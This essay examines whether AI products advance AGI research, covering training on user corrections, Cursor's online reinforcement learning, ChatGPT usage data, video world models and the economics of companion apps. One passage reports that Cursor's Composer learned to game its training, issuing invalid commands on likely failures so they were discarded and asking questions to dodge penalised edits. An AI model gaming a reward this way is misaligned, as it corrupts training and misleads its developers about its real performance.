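Qwen3-8B improved in every area tested, including maths and coding, when trained on selected conversations, so user corrections may slightly improve a model's ability as well as its conversational behaviour. But the gains were small, and the maths and coding gain disappeared when the conversations were chosen at random. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved a lot at general answers, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Frontier models are much stronger than either and may have less to learn from the same corrections.

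Jin and colleagues report a larger improvement, with their method raising the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. But the users in that experiment were simulated, because no public dataset contained real people correcting a chatbot on difficult reasoning. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had already marked the errors, and had an artificial user point to the faulty step. The result shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but not that ordinary users can identify the errors. Finding the mistake in a difficult proof takes expertise that a typical customer is unlikely to have.

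User feedback is particularly unreliable when users can't see whether the work succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small models learn every night from the day's tasks, in 127 simulated runs lasting two weeks to a year. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to update. The system read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test where users did know the outcome, learning worked for a while if the system filtered out polite reactions to failure.

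These were tiny models with artificial users, and a frontier laboratory could presumably filter its data much better. But filtering can't supply facts that the users didn't know. This limitation matters more as models improve, because users will less often be able to tell whether a difficult answer is right.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Laboratories can also teach difficult reasoning with problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the program only has to check the result, the model can discover methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

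The best-known published example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct answers to maths problems and for code that passed tests. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, it did this without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning, and the model developed long step-by-step reasoning during training. The method needs a large collection of problems, a reliable checker and a lot of compute to generate attempted solutions, but no record of what consumers ask. Running a popular chatbot uses chips that could otherwise be used for this training.

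No program can reliably decide whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is promising. User reactions might help models improve at this kind of work, if the users are good judges.

### Cursor's experiments

Some of the best evidence for learning from live use comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and offers a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day.

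Jain illustrates the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to make suggestions that meet that threshold. Cursor needs live users because the training requires data from the current version of the model. It releases a new version, collects users' reactions and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

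Users accepted the new model's suggestions at a 28% higher rate, and it made 21% fewer of them. Multiplying the two gives the change in the number of accepted suggestions:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

For the same amount of programming, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. Programmers no doubt appreciate this, and Jain acknowledges that a high acceptance rate depends partly on knowing when to suggest nothing. But it is mostly an improvement in tact. (The suggestions may also have become longer or more useful, which these figures would miss.)

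Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5. The code it wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The paper gives no starting rates, so the practical size of these gains is unclear. Users may have kept more code because Composer solved more problems, or because it was better at inferring what they wanted.

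Jackson and colleagues state that coding models are trained mainly in simulated programming environments and that this has worked very well. The person giving the instructions is the hardest part to simulate, and live data fills that gap. This is a narrower claim than saying that users teach the model to program.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid commands, so the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score.

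The argument for product data could become stronger as AI agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. A record of which day-long tasks succeeded in real companies would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Even ordinary records of people at work can be hard to replace. GitHub, which makes a rival coding assistant, first used finished changes to its own code to train a model to predict programmers' next edits. The model did worse than an ordinary language model because finished changes don't record how people edit. A laboratory could pay programmers to let it record their work, but hardly at the scale of 400 million requests a day.

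### What people ask ChatGPT

Most conversations with ChatGPT have little in common with research. The largest public study of them is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI. It used AI models to classify about 1.1 million messages sent from individual accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample excludes people who had opted out of training, so it roughly represents the conversations that OpenAI may train on.

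| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| General how-to advice | 8.5% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Mathematical calculation | 3% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% |

Writing, practical guidance and searches for information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Most of the writing requests were to edit, summarise or translate the user's own text. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Technical help, which includes programming and maths, fell from 12% to about 5% over a similar period. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to specialised tools that connect directly to OpenAI's models. If so, the messages most like research work moved to a service whose data OpenAI doesn't train on by default.

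The work-related share kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in summer 2026. Making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, covers the same kinds of account but excludes Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents technical use.

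People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 5% of them would be about 130 million daily requests for technical help. OpenAI therefore has plenty of technical questions, but it often lacks a reliable record of the outcome, since someone who copies code out of ChatGPT and closes the window leaves no sign of whether it worked.

### Which products provide useful data

Under the net-effect test, user data counts only if a laboratory couldn't have got it another way. For ordinary chat, the alternatives are quite good. Annotators can compare answers, as they did for InstructGPT, and Kleine Buening and colleagues got their improvements from 14,000 public conversations, a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT receives in a day. A laboratory with a hundredth of ChatGPT's users would have far more corrections than that. The billionth user may bring in advertising revenue, but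 their data probably adds very little that the model couldn't have learned from the first few million users.

Everyday chat data does help OpenAI make ChatGPT more usable. That presumably attracts subscribers, whose money can pay for research, but this benefit is financial. Companion chat looks like a poor source of data for general ability, since the heart-trained versions of Meta's model gained most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone matters most.

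The strongest case that user data makes models more capable comes from coding tools and agents. Their data shows what people want from real projects, a computer can partly check the outcomes, and users often know when the result is wrong. But Cursor's measured gains are small, and no laboratory has published a comparison between a frontier model trained with its users' data and an otherwise identical model trained without it. Access to the data is also limited. OpenAI can train on an individual's Codex tasks by default, but it needs a company's consent to train on the same work from a business account.

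## Does building video generators help towards AGI?

A product can give a laboratory useful techniques as well as money and data. When OpenAI launched the Sora app, its team argued that the app's video model was a step towards AI that understands the physical world. The argument predates the app by about a year and a half, and researchers have since tested it on many video models.

### How a video generator works

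OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first version of Sora, outlines how the model was trained. Training starts with a large collection of videos, each with a detailed description written by another AI model. A compression network reduces each video to a much smaller set of numbers, and software divides the result into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. The software then adds random noise to the patches, and the model learns to predict the clean patches from the noisy ones and the description.

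After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has clean patches that fit the description. A decoder turns the patches into pictures. Engineers call such a system a diffusion model.

Learning to remove noise from videos can teach a model some physics. If noise hides a thrown ball in the middle frames of a clip, the frames before and after still show roughly where it was. A model that has learned how thrown balls move will fill the gap more accurately than one that has learned only what balls look like, so training favours the first. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Without having physical laws built in, these models pick up some basic regularities from huge numbers of videos because this helps them remove the noise.

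But a model could also fill the gap without working out any general rule, by imitating the most similar clip in its training data or by taking the answer from the description. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has grasped the dynamics of the scene or just followed a prompt that told it to make the apple fall.

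### OpenAI's claim

The 2024 report was the first to make the claim that OpenAI later used to defend Sora, calling larger video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On the web page introducing Sora, OpenAI described the ability to understand and simulate the real world as "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

The evidence was a set of sample videos. When the camera moved, the scene kept its three-dimensional shape. People who went out of view often looked the same when they came back. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left a bite mark. If the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game's world and a player moving around in it. OpenAI had programmed none of this and attributed it purely to scale. It also admitted that Sora got breaking glass wrong, sometimes left food whole after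 somebody had eaten it, and let objects appear from nowhere. OpenAI didn't report how often any of these things happened.

The team's ambitions have grown since then. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles and two colleagues describe their hope that world simulators could one day run scientific experiments. That would be much harder than making a convincing video, because people run experiments when they don't already know the result.

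### Veo 3 and the mazes

The best evidence that video models learn more than how to make videos comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's own generator, Veo 3, a picture and an instruction, and had it make an eight-second video starting from that picture. They checked whether Veo 3 had completed the task. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged informally and seven that they measured. Google had trained Veo 3 for almost none of these tasks.

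In the maze test, the picture showed a red circle and a green goal, and a program checked whether the circle reached the goal without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten tries, while Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14%. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 got the number right up to 93% of the time within ten tries, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 also scored 0.77 on a test of tracing the edges of objects, where the best specialised program scores 0.90.

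Wiedemer and colleagues compare current video models with early language models, which were worse than specialised programs at most tasks but later replaced them. They expect video models to replace specialised programs in machine vision too. This is a weaker claim than that video leads to AGI, since a system could see very well and still be unable to plan a project or write a proof.

The maze result also needs some care. A success rate of 78% within ten tries is compatible with a rate as low as 14% for a single try:

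1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

Making ten attempts works when a program can pick out the correct one, as it can with a maze, but would be less useful for a robot carrying a cup of coffee. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra attempts made maze solving 10% to 20% more reliable, but adds that the gains level off on hard mazes.

Google's service also has a language model rewrite each prompt before it reaches the video model, which makes it harder to tell which model solved a task. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, for example. In their maze tests, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the path from the picture alone, so Veo 3 probably found it itself. When they gave Gemini the small mazes as text, however, it beat Veo 3.

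Veo 3 was also inconsistent. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, it did worse than random guessing. When it had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the wording of the prompt changed its success rate by 40 to 64 percentage points. Wiedemer and colleagues rightly argue that their scores are a lower bound on its ability, because a better prompt might always exist. Anyone relying on the model would still need to find that prompt.

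Guo, Chen and colleagues were less impressed when they tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning a month later, generating six videos for each prompt (*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, 2025). Veo 3 handled short, simple paths and obvious objects fairly well, but it failed almost every time on long routes with many branches and had trouble following abstract rules. They concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own but might help a separate reasoning model.

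Some videos reach the right ending through steps that are physically impossible or that the prompt forbids. *VGI-Bench* (2026) gives examples in which a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays put, and in which cars drive through walls they were supposed to avoid. So a checker has to follow the whole path, as Google's did. A maze solution that passes this check shows that the model can follow a visible rule over many frames without special training. It doesn't show whether the model can handle forces or weight, because the circle in the maze has neither.

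### Tests of physics

A convincing video of a bouncing ball is weak evidence that a model can predict how balls bounce, since the model may have been trained on thousands of similar clips. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by controlling all the training data. They trained small video models from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls that rolled, collided or fell, then compared the balls' speed in newly generated videos with the correct speed.

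The models were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. In the simplest task, a ball rolling steadily, one model's error fell to 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Neither larger models nor an increase in data from 30,000 to 3 million videos fixed this.

The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the nearest example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball turn round without any physical cause, presumably because the closest match was a fast ball going the other way. Another model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When Kang and colleagues gave it a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square.

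The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. People judged 67% of the videos of unfamiliar combinations physically wrong when the training data contained six combinations, but only 10% when it contained 60. This may explain why commercial generators' videos look so good, since their training data is so varied that most prompts combine things they have seen. But the models tested were tiny, with at most 456 million parameters, so we can't tell from their failures what a much larger model can learn.

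Luo, Yu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested full-sized video models in November 2026 for *The Flip Test* (2026). They made 300 pairs of almost identical pictures that lead to different outcomes. One pair shows a box on the edge of a table. In the first picture, the box is a few millimetres short of the tipping point and will stay, and in the second it is a few millimetres past it and will fall. The model gets one picture at a time, with a prompt that names the possible outcomes but gives no hint about which is right. It passes a pair only if both videos show the correct outcome, so random guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25%.

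The best of the 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. On the half of the pairs that came from a physics simulator, no model scored above 5.3%. The table covers the other half, which show realistic everyday scenes.

| What made the prediction | Realistic pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Best video model | 31.3% |
| Best video model, after the prompt told it the outcome | 86.7% |
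| A language model that can read images | 87.3% |
| The same language model, measuring the picture with code | 93.3% |

The video models scored below chance mainly because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, which guarantees one mistake. They did this in 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. The scoring also counted a video as wrong if its outcome was unclear. A model that always makes the box fall will be right about half the time, and viewers who see only a correct video will think the model understands when boxes fall.

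When the prompt included the answer, the best model could usually draw it. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that video models fail mainly because they miss the decisive detail in the picture. Larger and newer models did little better, which casts some doubt on OpenAI's prediction that scale would turn video generators into simulators.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They took six existing video models and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a hanging lamp during an earthquake. Before this, no model could produce a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards all six made the lamp respond most strongly to shaking near its natural rhythm, as a real lamp does. Five also reproduced a subtle law, that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones:

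time for a wide swing ≈ time for a small swing × (1 + θ²/16)

Here θ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians. A 60° swing takes only about 7% longer than a 10° one, and the effect was barely visible in the training videos. The models learned it even though they were trained only to remove noise, with no reward for obeying physics. This is roughly what the argument for world simulators predicts.

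But the models needed the special training, and they still had trouble starting from a still picture. When Li and colleagues gave them a picture of a lamp raised to 60° and released, only Wan generated the correct swing, in three of four runs. Another model left the lamp frozen in the air. When the models started from two seconds of movement, five of the six got it right. Wan also averaged 14% in *The Flip Test*. Both results would make sense if video models can learn a physical law but often can't infer from one picture which situation it shows.

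Broader tests mostly agree that appearance runs ahead of physics:

- Du, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, had experts look for physical errors in videos from five leading models. They found at least one in 83.3% of the videos with an outside view and 93.5% of those filmed as if through someone's eyes.
- *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) found that Sora 2 and Veo 3 nearly always drew the right objects but were much weaker on actions and physical interactions. Both did far better than the open models it tested.
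- In *PVBench* (2026), some of the models with the best picture quality ranked lower on physics.

These benchmarks use deliberately hard scenes, so they don't show how often ordinary clips go wrong. A glitch also matters more in a video used to train a robot, which might then drop something, than in a joke clip, where the person making it may not notice.

### Worlds that respond to actions

An ordinary video generator produces a finished clip, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup or leaves it alone. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Google has gone furthest in turning video generation into a world model.

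In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that turns a written prompt into a scene a user can move through, generated at 24 frames a second. They called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because an AI agent could practise in an unlimited number of simulated worlds. In January 2026 Google let American subscribers to its most expensive AI plan try Genie 3 in an app called Project Genie. Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026) reports that each session could last only 60 seconds, because generating a world in real time takes so much computing power.

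Genie 4 followed in October. It adds sound and lets users change the weather or introduce a character by typing while the scene runs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google originally said that Genie 3 managed "a few minutes", so the comparison may be with the one-minute sessions. Genie 4 also depends on language models. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Gemini "monitors and steers the scene" to keep it coherent.

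Companies have begun using these systems to develop self-driving cars and robots. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. In a robotics experiment, a Gemini model broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that a robot could make mistakes in simulation first. The newspaper doesn't report whether this improved the robots' performance. Details still drift in longer simulations, which limits how long an agent can usefully practise.

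Safety testing for cars is a demanding use for a video-based world model. Waymo presumably wants to simulate rare events that its cars have hardly ever recorded, such as an animal on a motorway. The experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that a model with varied training might simulate such an event correctly if it combines familiar things. They are less encouraging about speeds or forces outside the range of the training data.

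### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees that AI needs a model of the world but thinks predicting every pixel is wasteful. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), a Meta paper he co-authored, gives the example of a field of grass. A video generator has to place each blade, although nobody could predict where it goes and its position makes no difference to most decisions. The V-JEPA 2 model instead turns a video into an abstract summary, a list of numbers, and learns to predict the summary of hidden parts of the video. It can therefore ignore the grass and keep track of a ball rolling through it.

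Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then added less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm so that it could learn what the arm's movements do. To carry out a task, the robot gets a picture of the goal. It tries out possible actions in the model and chooses the one that minimises this distance:

distance = | predicted summary after the action − summary of the goal picture |

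It makes the first move, looks again and repeats the calculation. Assran and colleagues compared this method with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had further trained on robot recordings. Each success rate below comes from ten attempts in one laboratory.

| | Cosmos (predicts video) | V-JEPA 2 (predicts summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to plan one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
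| Options considered in each round | 80 | 800 |
| Reaching a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 0% | 80% |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many options in a fifteenth of the time, making it about 150 times faster per option. Across two laboratories, it picked up and placed the cup 80% of the time, compared with 15% for Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded movements without predicting their results. This is a measured gain from giving a robot a world model, although the sample was small, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

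The comparison with Cosmos is less conclusive. The Cosmos model had 7 billion parameters, several times as many as V-JEPA 2, so part of the difference in speed comes from size. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so a team with more experience of it might have had better results. V-JEPA 2 also had limitations. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, and the robot needed pictures of intermediate steps to get through longer tasks.

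If LeCun is right, a laboratory that wants a world model for robots should build something it couldn't sell as a video app, and making videos prettier contributes little to that goal. People watch Sora's videos for the detail that he considers a waste of computing power, while V-JEPA 2's predictions are lists of numbers with no entertainment value.

According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, video generators capture patterns that go with physical behaviour, such as things generally falling down. The survey leaves open whether passively watching video can ever be enough or whether a model must also act and see what happens. The robot recordings helped V-JEPA 2 learn what happens when a robot acts. Luo and colleagues recommend having an AI agent measure the scene, a physics program calculate what happens where necessary, and the video model only draw the result.

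### Brockman's case for text models

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks a lab can reach AGI without building video generators. He told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that text intelligence "is going to go to AGI", and that OpenAI had settled the debate over whether a text model could have a real conception of how the world works. His evidence included a model that took 12 hours to solve a problem a physicist had been working on for some time.

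That example shows that a language model can reason about physics, but solving a theoretical problem is very different from judging whether a stack of books will fall. *The Flip Test* supports Brockman better, though his interview predates it by months. From the same pictures, a language model predicted the outcome far more accurately than any video model. A model therefore doesn't need to generate a video of the box falling to predict that it will fall.

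This support has limits. The language model was right about only 38% of the pictures nearest the tipping point until it could measure them with code. *Principia* (2026) tested whether language models that can read images could tell physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones. Most did about as well as chance, and the best was right 67% of the time. Language models may therefore be better at predicting a simple outcome than at noticing when a movement is wrong, and a robot would need to do both.

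"Text models" is also a misleading name, because Brockman argues that one kind of model should do everything, including images and speech. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on the GPT models, he replied "absolutely, yes", and said the choice was about timing, not relative importance. He made these comments while defending the closure of Sora.

If AGI means AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do, Brockman's view is the most plausible of the three, because language models already do much of that work and no one has shown that generating video improves them. If AGI must also handle physical objects, a world model seems likely to help, and the V-JEPA 2 experiments are early evidence that it does. The strongest claim, that making video generators larger will by itself lead to general intelligence, has the least support. Veo 3's rapid improvement over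 Veo 2 supports it, but the physics tests of late 2026 still found basic failures in much newer models.

### What did the Sora app add?

OpenAI closed the app but kept the team working on world simulation for robots, a use Brockman described as "still a little bit in the research phase". The company evidently thought this work could continue without an app, which raises the question of what the app had contributed to it.

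The Sora app can't have helped to create Sora 2, because OpenAI released the two together. It might have helped with the next version. Users wrote prompts, remixed each other's clips and showed by their behaviour which ones they liked, and some must have noticed impossible movements. But people often like a clip because it is impossible, so their reactions don't reliably show whether its physics is realistic. OpenAI also cancelled the training of new video models when it closed the app, so it had little opportunity to use the data it had collected.

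Sora's clips would be even less useful for robots, which need recordings that connect a movement to its result. Meta used 62 hours of such recordings to get its robot arm to pick up cups. The Sora app collected none, because its users typed a description and waited for a video.

Google's experience also suggests that this research can advance without a mass audience. Google announced Genie 3 five months before any subscriber could use it, and then kept the sessions short. It intends to use feedback from people who try the technology through Project Genie to improve the controls and picture quality. A small trial can supply that kind of feedback at much lower cost than a free social network.

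The best argument for the app is that its popularity may have protected the video team for a while inside a company where chips were hard to get for anything but language models. But once that popularity faded, managers had a reason to cut the video work.

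## Do erotica and companion features help or hinder research?

OpenAI could argue that Sora's video model was research into the physical world. Two weeks after Sora launched, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica, and he defended that plan as a matter of adults' freedom. His defense doesn't depend on how erotica affects research. But erotica and AI companions could help research by keeping subscribers or supplying data, or hinder it by using up chips and engineers' time.

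### Adult mode in ChatGPT

In an August 2025 interview, Altman gave a sexual avatar as an example of something that would increase ChatGPT's growth but that OpenAI had chosen not to add. Musk's company xAI, by contrast, put flirtatious companions, drawn as 3D anime characters, into its Grok chatbot app, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will soon sext with verified adults*.

OpenAI changed its position on 14 October, when Altman promised erotica for verified adults from December, as eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* (2025) reported. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as admitting that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He argued that the company now had better tools and could safely relax most of the restrictions.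 He also promised users the option of a more human-like personality, closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that spring.

OpenAI did not release erotica in ChatGPT in December because Altman had declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In March a spokesperson announced another delay because the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, including "gains in intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's restrictions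 on erotic content remained in force.

The spokesperson came close to saying that erotica competes with making the models smarter. This is weak evidence because the same sentence mentioned improvements to ChatGPT's personality and personalisation, which are also product work. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, gives several other reasons for shelving the feature. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. Some employees could not reconcile the engineering effort with OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Grok was a recent example of that risk. Its users had flooded X with sexualised images of real people, including minors, and some regions banned Grok, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

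### Character.AI's plan for AGI

The chatbot company Character.AI is a useful test of companions as a route to AGI, because its founders chose that route deliberately and its bankruptcy has since made its finances public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded it after leaving Google in 2021, when Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

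Shazeer thought language models needed scale more than anything else. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he reasons that nobody would spend a billion or a trillion dollars on them until somebody showed "a massively valuable application". Companions were a quick way to do that, because a chatbot doctor must not make things up, whereas invention is a feature in an imaginary friend. He wanted Character.AI to be "an AGI company and a product-first company", and he expected the product to force his team to work on problems whose solutions would generalise.

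Memory is a good example of such a problem. In 2023 the model could take in only a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) at a time. As Shazeer admitted, "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour". A longer memory would help nearly any AI system. The company also had to serve its models very cheaply, because people who used the service on a given day spent about two hours on it. Shazeer said in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) that users role-played with video game and anime characters, and that many were lonely or troubled.

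The first part of the plan worked when investors put in $150 million in early 2023, but that was far too little for a frontier laboratory. The model Character.AI was running that September had cost about $2 million in computing to train, a small fraction of any plausible estimate for GPT-4o.

In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders and some of their researchers. Character.AI said that "personalized superintelligence" had once required it to train its own models from scratch, but that many good models were now available from others (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had given up on its founders' aspirations and now relied mainly on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism.

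It is hard to say whether AGI research gained from the deal. Google rehired two prized researchers. Character.AI also got more funding, but VentureBeat reports that this was for building personalised products. The founders may have learned things at the start-up that they could not have learned at Google, which would not let them launch. If so, those lessons are the companion business's main contribution to frontier research.

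### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The table shows its best month for revenue, August 2026, reconstructed from figures in Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*, which both draw on the news site 404 Media's reporting about the court papers. The computing and staff costs are monthly averages for January to August, and other costs are whatever remains.

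| August 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Advertising | 2.5 |
| Computing | −7.0 |
| Pay and benefits | −2.5 |
| All other costs | about −4 to −5 |
| Loss | −8 to −9 |

For each of its 12 million monthly users, the company took in about 44 cents and spent 58 cents on computing chips. Even with no lawsuits or other expenses, it would have lost about $4 million that month.

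The other costs presumably include legal expenses. Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several suits by families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued later, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Even if all the other costs were legal expenses, they would explain only about half of the loss.

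The lawsuits probably did more damage by frightening away investors. The company approached 28 possible funders and got one offer, which proved unworkable. Legal pressure also led it to bar under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives its audience as 20 million monthly users in February 2025. In 2026 it had 12 million. Because the average user cost more to serve than they brought in, losing some of them may have reduced the company's loss.

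Character.AI's strategy is the hardest part to judge. The company introduced advertising only in mid-2025, and within about a year ads supplied nearly half of its revenue, so an earlier start might have helped. But 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes how the ads and usage limits infuriated the remaining users. Giving up its own models probably saved money, since computing costs fell by about half from $13.8 million a month in 2024. But by the time the company went bankrupt, it had been out of the race for AGI for two years. Its collapse is therefore evidence about the economics of companion chat, but it is little help in judging whether Shazeer's original plan could have worked with more money.

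In December a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won Character.ai's app and business at auction with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge still has to approve both deals. Disney seems to have valued the staff more highly than anyone valued the business. It offered 66 of them jobs at a combined $60 million a year, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*.

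Other companion apps have made more money from their users than Character.AI has. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Chai earns about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, partly by running its own small models, and that Replika earns more per user by relying on subscriptions. Revenue isn't profit, but these examples are a reason not to assume that every companion app will end as Character.AI did.

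### What a large laboratory could gain

All these businesses are tiny compared with OpenAI. Character.AI would have earned $64 million in a year at the rate of its best month. Adding Chai brings the total to roughly $100 million, or 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion in November 2026.

A feature inside ChatGPT could be worth more than a whole companion company, however, because ChatGPT has about 100 million subscribers to lose. Suppose that adult mode persuaded 1% of them not to cancel (the percentage is invented). At about $16 a month each:

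1,000,000 × $16 × 12 ≈ $190 million a year

That is three times Character.AI's revenue at its peak rate, and OpenAI would earn it without finding new customers. It is also only 1% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, before subtracting the cost of serving those subscribers. OpenAI hasn't published a forecast for adult mode, so outsiders can't tell whether 1% is too high or too low. If erotica put off business customers, who supply half of OpenAI's revenue, losing a small share of that revenue could easily cancel the gain.

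Serving the text would take few chips. Character.AI spent 58 cents on a month of conversation with a user who might chat for two hours a day. Forbes estimated that one ten-second Sora clip cost $1.30, more than twice as much. A frontier model would be more expensive to run than the models Character.AI used, and voices and animated avatars would add to the cost. Even so, critics who group erotica with AI video overlook a very large difference in computing costs.

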